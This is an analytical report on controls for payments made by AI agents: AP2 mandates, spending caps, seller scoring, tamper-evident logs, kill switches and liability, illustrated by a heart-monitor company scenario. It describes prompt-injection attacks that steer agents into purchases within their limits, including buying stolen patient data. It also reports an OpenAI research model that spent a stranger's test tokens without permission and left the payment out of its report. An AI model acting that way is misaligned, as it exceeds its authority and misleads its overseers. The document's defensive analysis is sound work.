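Davidovic and Tourpe divide an agent's payment into three layers. In the intent layer, the agent works out what the user wants, searches for it and proposes a purchase. In the authorisation layer, ordinary software checks the proposal against fixed rules, such as spending limits and sanctions lists. In the settlement layer, the payment system moves the money as instructed, without reinterpreting the instruction. The layers are separate because an AI model may respond to the same request with different purchases on different days, while fixed rules always give the same result for the same proposal.

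The three layers are a recommendation for designers, and many existing systems don't have them. An agent that holds its own private key has no real authorisation layer, because a blockchain requires only a valid signature. The OpenAI research model that took a stranger's test tokens had no permission to spend any, but once it found a usable key, it could make the payment without any further check.

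Even a well-separated system has a legal problem. Under most payment law, firms are expected to be able to trace each payment to an instruction from the account holder. A user who sends an agent shopping approves some general limits but may never see the individual purchase. Davidovic and Tourpe think the law should broaden authorisation to include approval of such limits, provided others can verify the limits.

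### Signed mandates

Google's AP2 is a detailed attempt to make those limits verifiable. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of signed mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies handling the payment. Both start out "open", with the user's conditions, and the agent "closes" them for a particular purchase.

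Suppose the heart-monitor company's owner wants her agent to buy market research while she is travelling:

1. The agent drafts open mandates that contain her conditions and the agent's public key.
2. A separate program without an AI model shows her the drafts. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the program signs them.
3. The agent finds a report for $80, and the seller sends a signed description of the item and price.
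4. The agent signs closed mandates for this purchase. A hash ties each one to the open mandate it came from.
5. The company that keeps her card or wallet details checks the payment against her conditions and releases a payment token.
6. The seller checks the item against her conditions and takes the payment. The agent gets signed receipts.

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the conditions can include lists of sellers and items, a maximum per payment, a total budget, dates, and how often the agent may pay. To enforce the budget, the checker adds the new payment to the total so far. If the agent has already spent $530 of $600, the checker refuses the payment for the $80 report.

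To enforce an agent's budget, someone has to track its total spending. GLEIF distinguishes a mandate's text, which stays the same, from its state, such as how much of the budget is left or whether the user has cancelled it. Card companies already check available funds at each purchase, but on an open blockchain no single company tracks an agent's total. If two firms accepted the same $600 mandate without comparing records, the agent could spend $1,200.

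AP2 also limits what each company learns. The agent has to hide conditions that don't concern the current purchase, so a seller doesn't see which competitors were on the list. The maximum price is in the payment mandate, which isn't meant for the seller, though a seller that processes its own payments might see it. The seller has a record of the item, and the payment company has a record of the money. Neither needs the other's record unless there is a dispute, when a shared hash connects the two.

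AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which a stranger's text tricks an agent into following the instructions it contains. They therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker and try only to limit the damage. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, concludes that a payment with valid signatures may still not reflect the user's wishes if someone manipulated the agent beforehand. The limits are also optional, and *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) points out that they protect users only if whoever builds the mandate fills them in.

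A manipulated agent can do a lot of harm within its limits. Suppose an owner lets her agent pay any seller up to $50 at a time and $600 in total. The agent reads text on a web page that manipulates it into buying a series of reports at $49 each. Twelve payments cost her $588, and every one meets her conditions. A list of allowed sellers would prevent this, but the agent then couldn't buy from a good seller she had never heard of, and finding such sellers is part of the reason for using an agent.

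Spending limits for each user don't limit how much an attacker can take in total. Participants in Clifford Chance's June 2026 roundtable noted that one malicious text can exploit the same weakness in thousands of agents at once. If 10,000 agents each bought a $49 report, the attacker would make $490,000, and few victims would go to the police over $49.

### Budgets, approvals and checks on sellers

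Amazon sells a simpler control in AgentCore payments, a service for companies that build agents. The Paypers' *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* explains that every payment belongs to a session with a spending limit and an expiry time, and that Amazon's infrastructure rejects any payment that would exceed the limit. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the agent can spend up to $100 in an hour. The agent can't raise the limit, open a new session or see the wallet's key, so the limit holds even if someone tricks the model.

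Such a cap also works as an automatic stop. At x402's average of 26.5 cents a payment, an agent stuck in a loop and paying once a second would use up $100 in a little over six minutes. Without the cap, it would spend about $950 an hour. But the cap applies only to a single session, so if the company's own software opens a new $100 session every hour, the agent can spend $2,400 a day.

Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval for large or risky payments. This takes little of the owner's time if most payments are tiny, since an owner who approves everything above $20 may be interrupted only once a month. But a manipulated agent could avoid that threshold by paying a stranger $15 twice instead of $30 once. Adding up the payments to each seller makes this harder, but the stranger can use several addresses. Waiting for approval can also cause problems if a company's payments are timed to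 depend on one another.

The person who approves a payment needs facts that the agent can't alter. AP2 provides some by having the seller sign the item and the price, but that doesn't help much if the seller is the attacker.

The company t54 checks the seller before every payment. Its software gives the seller a single score based on the history of its blockchain address, whether its website looks like a scam, its social media presence, and whether its service is working. If the score is too low, a fixed program blocks the payment, and the model can't override it. HKU SPACE's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a Hong Kong college's repost of an Amazon blog post, reports that the check has handled over 20 million payments of between a tenth of a cent and one cent each, without a person approving any of them.

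Those payments add up to somewhere between $20,000 and $200,000, so they provide little evidence of how well the check works on purchases large enough to attract thieves. The company gives no figures for how many bad sellers it let through or how many honest ones it blocked. A new seller could easily score badly because it has little history. The check also covers only the seller, not the purchase, and a respectable data company may sell things that this agent should not buy. It creates another observer too, because t54 learns which sellers each agent wants to pay.

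### What the operator's log adds

None of these controls can show whether a purchase served the user's purpose. To check that, an auditor needs a log that links the user's instruction, the text the agent read, its reasoning, the proposed payment, the result of each check and the transaction's identifier. The auditor can then distinguish a purchase the user asked for from one caused by a trick or a misunderstanding, which would look the same on a ledger.

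Jill Willard, technology chief of the payments company Ixopay, wants companies to be able to replay a purchase from the human instruction to the payment. In PYMNTS's *Smarter Tokens Could Make AI Purchases Auditable* (2026), she argues that no part of today's payment systems takes intent into account. This is true of x402 but slightly exaggerated as a general claim, since Visa compares what an agent tries to buy with what the user typed.

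An agent shouldn't keep the log of its own spending. HKU SPACE's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* warns against relying on an agent's code to record its own actions. Amazon's service instead automatically logs the session, wallet, amount and outcome of each payment, though not why the agent paid. If an agent left a purchase out of its final report, as OpenAI's research model did, this log would expose the omission, as long as the agent had paid through the service.

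Even an automatic log is weak evidence if only the operator has it, since the operator may delete or edit entries, or go bankrupt. Under AP2, the seller and the payment companies each keep their own part of the evidence, but the specification leaves open how long they must keep it and how anyone can obtain it.

An outsider can guard against later changes to the log without reading it. Every evening, the operator combines the day's entries with the previous day's hash, computes a new 64-character hash and sends it to an auditor. The hash reveals nothing about the purchases. If the operator changes an entry from March, the hashes for that day and every later day no longer match the ones the auditor received. To find a payment that the operator never logged, the auditor still needs an independent record, such as a bank statement or a public ledger.

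Some companies go further and sign the evidence for each payment as it happens. HKU SPACE's *Pay with confidence* (2026) describes a system from Solv Labs in which protected hardware certifies the evidence and an outside service checks each payment against the rules. GLEIF describes a similar product from the security company Terminal 3. Any AI model can plan the purchase, but a separate program on protected hardware holds the keys, applies the rules and writes the record. Such records would be much harder for an operator to falsify, although everyone then depends on the hardware, as with A402's vault.

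A log of this kind reveals much more than a list of payments, so sharing it widely is a bad idea. An auditor investigating one purchase needs that purchase's entries and perhaps the ones around it, and the operator can keep the rest private.

### Stopping an agent and freezing its money

A final payment may be impossible to reverse, so Davidovic and Tourpe want "kill switches" that can interrupt agents before a payment is final. Automated trading already has kill switches, but a regulated firm or an exchange is in charge there. An agent that works across several platforms may have no single organisation in charge. Someone who takes control of a kill switch can also use it to shut down honest businesses. Davidovic and Tourpe therefore recommend several switches controlled by different parties, with milder measures before a complete shutdown.

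The heart-monitor company's owner could start by blocking sellers the agent hasn't used before. If that isn't enough, she could cancel its mandate, move the remaining money out of its wallet, and finally switch the agent off. These steps work well if she or a separate program controls the wallet's key, but if the agent holds the key, a copy of it on another computer could go on paying after she has switched off the original agent.

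When Circle freezes the USDC at an address, the agent using that address may still be able to spend from another wallet or in a different token. If Circle waits for a court order, the freeze will usually come too late to catch a thief's money. The "hold law" that the US Treasury has proposed might help here. A short hold would also do less damage if the suspicion turned out to be wrong, though even one day without money could ruin an agent's work.

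Circle can't single out stolen money inside a shielded pool. A pool could be built so that an operator can suspend a single account, but its users would then have to trust the operator not to abuse this power.

### Who pays for the mistake

Participants at the June 2026 roundtable disagreed about who should be liable. Several thought the question raised little that was new, since courts have long dealt with human agents and automated trading. They thought existing rules were mostly sufficient for consumer purchases with clear limits, and that companies could settle liability in their contracts. Others replied that nobody has decided who is responsible if an agent does something its user never expected, and that software can't be punished the way a dishonest employee can.

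They also disagreed about agent identity. Some considered it a new problem and the key to deciding who is responsible. Others called it a "red herring" because an agent is just software, and one suggested that responsibility would depend on who owns the hardware.

Ownership of the hardware seems a poor guide to who should pay when an agent's purchase causes harm. GLEIF reports that Thomas Hardjono of MIT counted five parties in a typical agent payment: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud provider, the payment startup and the bank. The cloud provider owns the computers but may know less about the purchase than any of the others. The sceptics are right that naming the agent doesn't decide which of the five should pay. But it can help a victim find them, and the mandate and the log can then show what each one agreed to and did.

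Participants at the roundtable discussed a shopper who sets a limit of £200 and an agent that finds the product for £202. If the limit is in a signed mandate, the seller or payment company can refuse the payment, and would have trouble blaming the user if it accepted. The case is harder if the user told the agent to spend "about £200". The participants expected early lawsuits over agents that run up large bills pursuing something the user did ask for. Davidovic and Tourpe add that when an agent sends money to the wrong place, existing rules don't clearly separate unauthorised use from carelessness by the user.

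A victim also needs a person or company that can pay damages, because an AI agent can't own assets or owe damages under existing law. A bank can often reverse a card charge, but an x402 payment may involve no firm that could do the same. The roundtable discussed insurance and deposits for larger transactions. A deposit can compensate a victim without revealing who the operator is, as long as someone neutral decides whether the claim is valid.

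### One improper purchase among 2,001

Suppose the heart-monitor company gives its agent $600 for November. The agent spends $500 on 2,000 articles and data queries, an average of 25 cents each. A web page also tricks it into paying $30 for a "patient survey", which is a stolen list of people with heart disease. This purchase is within the monthly budget and below the $50 limit per payment. The purchase is missing from the agent's own log, and the agent returns the remaining $70 at the end of the month. In January, police arrest the seller and look for the seller's customers.

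What happens next depends on how the agent paid. Here are four designs:

- **Public ledger:** the agent pays over x402 from one self-hosted wallet.
- **Regulated account:** a licensed firm knows the company, holds its money and pays sellers from the firm's own account.
- **Fully private pool:** the agent pays inside a shielded pool and has the only keys.
- **Pool with selective disclosure:** a separate program signs the payments, the owner and her auditor have viewing keys, and the pool's operator can open one account for the police.

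The last feature resembles a plan for zERC20, a private transfer system that GLEIF describes. After a valid legal request, the system's operator would give investigators a key to one account's history, without the account holder's consent.

| Who learns what | Public ledger | Regulated account | Fully private pool | Pool with selective disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | All 2,001 payments | All 2,001, with sellers' names | That $530 is gone | All 2,001 payments |
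| Seller | The agent's address and its other payments | The amount and the firm's name | The amount | The amount, and any facts the agent proves |
| Auditor | The same as the user, for known wallets | The firm's own records | What the user can show | The same as the user |
| Police | All payments, and a name from an exchange | The name and payments, from the firm | What they find on seized computers | One account's history, from the operator |
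| Public | All addresses, amounts and times | At most the firm's totals | That payments took place | That payments took place |

The sellers also know what they sold, in every design.

| Task | Public ledger | Regulated account | Fully private pool | Pool with selective disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent | Only with a stricter limit outside the agent | Only if the firm has a stricter limit or rejects the seller | No | Only if the signing program has a stricter limit |
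| Detect | Yes, if someone compares the records | Yes, if someone compares the records | Partly | Yes, if someone compares the records |
| Attribute | Probably | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if the operator cooperates |
| Stop | Partly, since the agent has the key | Yes | Partly, since the agent has the key | Yes |
| Compensate | Unlikely | Possible | Very unlikely | Unlikely |

An approval limit of $20 would have stopped the purchase and interrupted the owner once, on any system where the agent doesn't control the key. Preventing a purchase depends little on who can see the payments.

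The extra payment is easy to detect in three of the designs, because the payment record has 2,001 entries and the agent's log has 2,000. The $30 also stands out by its size. In the fully private pool, the owner expects $100 back and gets $70, so she knows something is wrong but not where the money went.

The purchase would be much harder to detect if the list had cost 25 cents and the agent had logged it as a market survey. An auditor who checked 100 purchases at random would have a 5% chance of picking it. Checking all of them by hand, at the earlier estimate of $4 each, would cost about $8,000 to review less than $501 of spending. A second AI model could do an initial check cheaply, but the page that fooled the agent might fool that model too.

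To attribute the purchase, the police start with the seller's records. On the public ledger, those records lead to the agent's wallet and from there to the exchange that funded it. The regulated firm can look up which customer's agent made the payment. In the pool with selective disclosure, the operator opens the seller's account, which shows the company's payment. In the fully private pool, the seller's records show only that $30 arrived, unless the seller also kept the buyer's internet address.

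The easier it is to trace an agent's purchases to its owner, the more the owner needs good logs. If a web page tricks her agent into buying stolen patient data and the police trace the purchase to her company, she has to show that the agent was tricked. If the purchase is missing from the agent's log, the omission looks like an attempt to hide it. She needs a record that someone else kept, including the text the agent read before it paid.

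The regulated firm gives her the best chance of getting her $30 back, because it has money and a contract with her. The other designs can give her good evidence but no one to recover the money from. If losses like this were typical, an insurer would have to charge her at least 6% of her ordinary spending to cover them. The patients' loss is more serious, and helping them depends on finding everyone who bought the list.

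The regulated account performs the most tasks and hides the purchases from the public, but it gives one firm the company's complete purchase history, which that firm could misuse, lose to hackers or hand over too readily. The pool with selective disclosure does nearly as well at detection and attribution. Its operator doesn't have to read every payment routinely, but can open accounts without asking their holders. The public ledger also does fairly well at detection and attribution, but it exposes 2,000 proper purchases to competitors in order to find one improper one.

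The comparison changes if the owner wanted the stolen list and told the agent to buy it. Her budget and approval limit are then useless, because they only protect her from her agent. The police would have to rely on the ledger, the firm or the pool's operator, and she could avoid all three by choosing the fully private pool.
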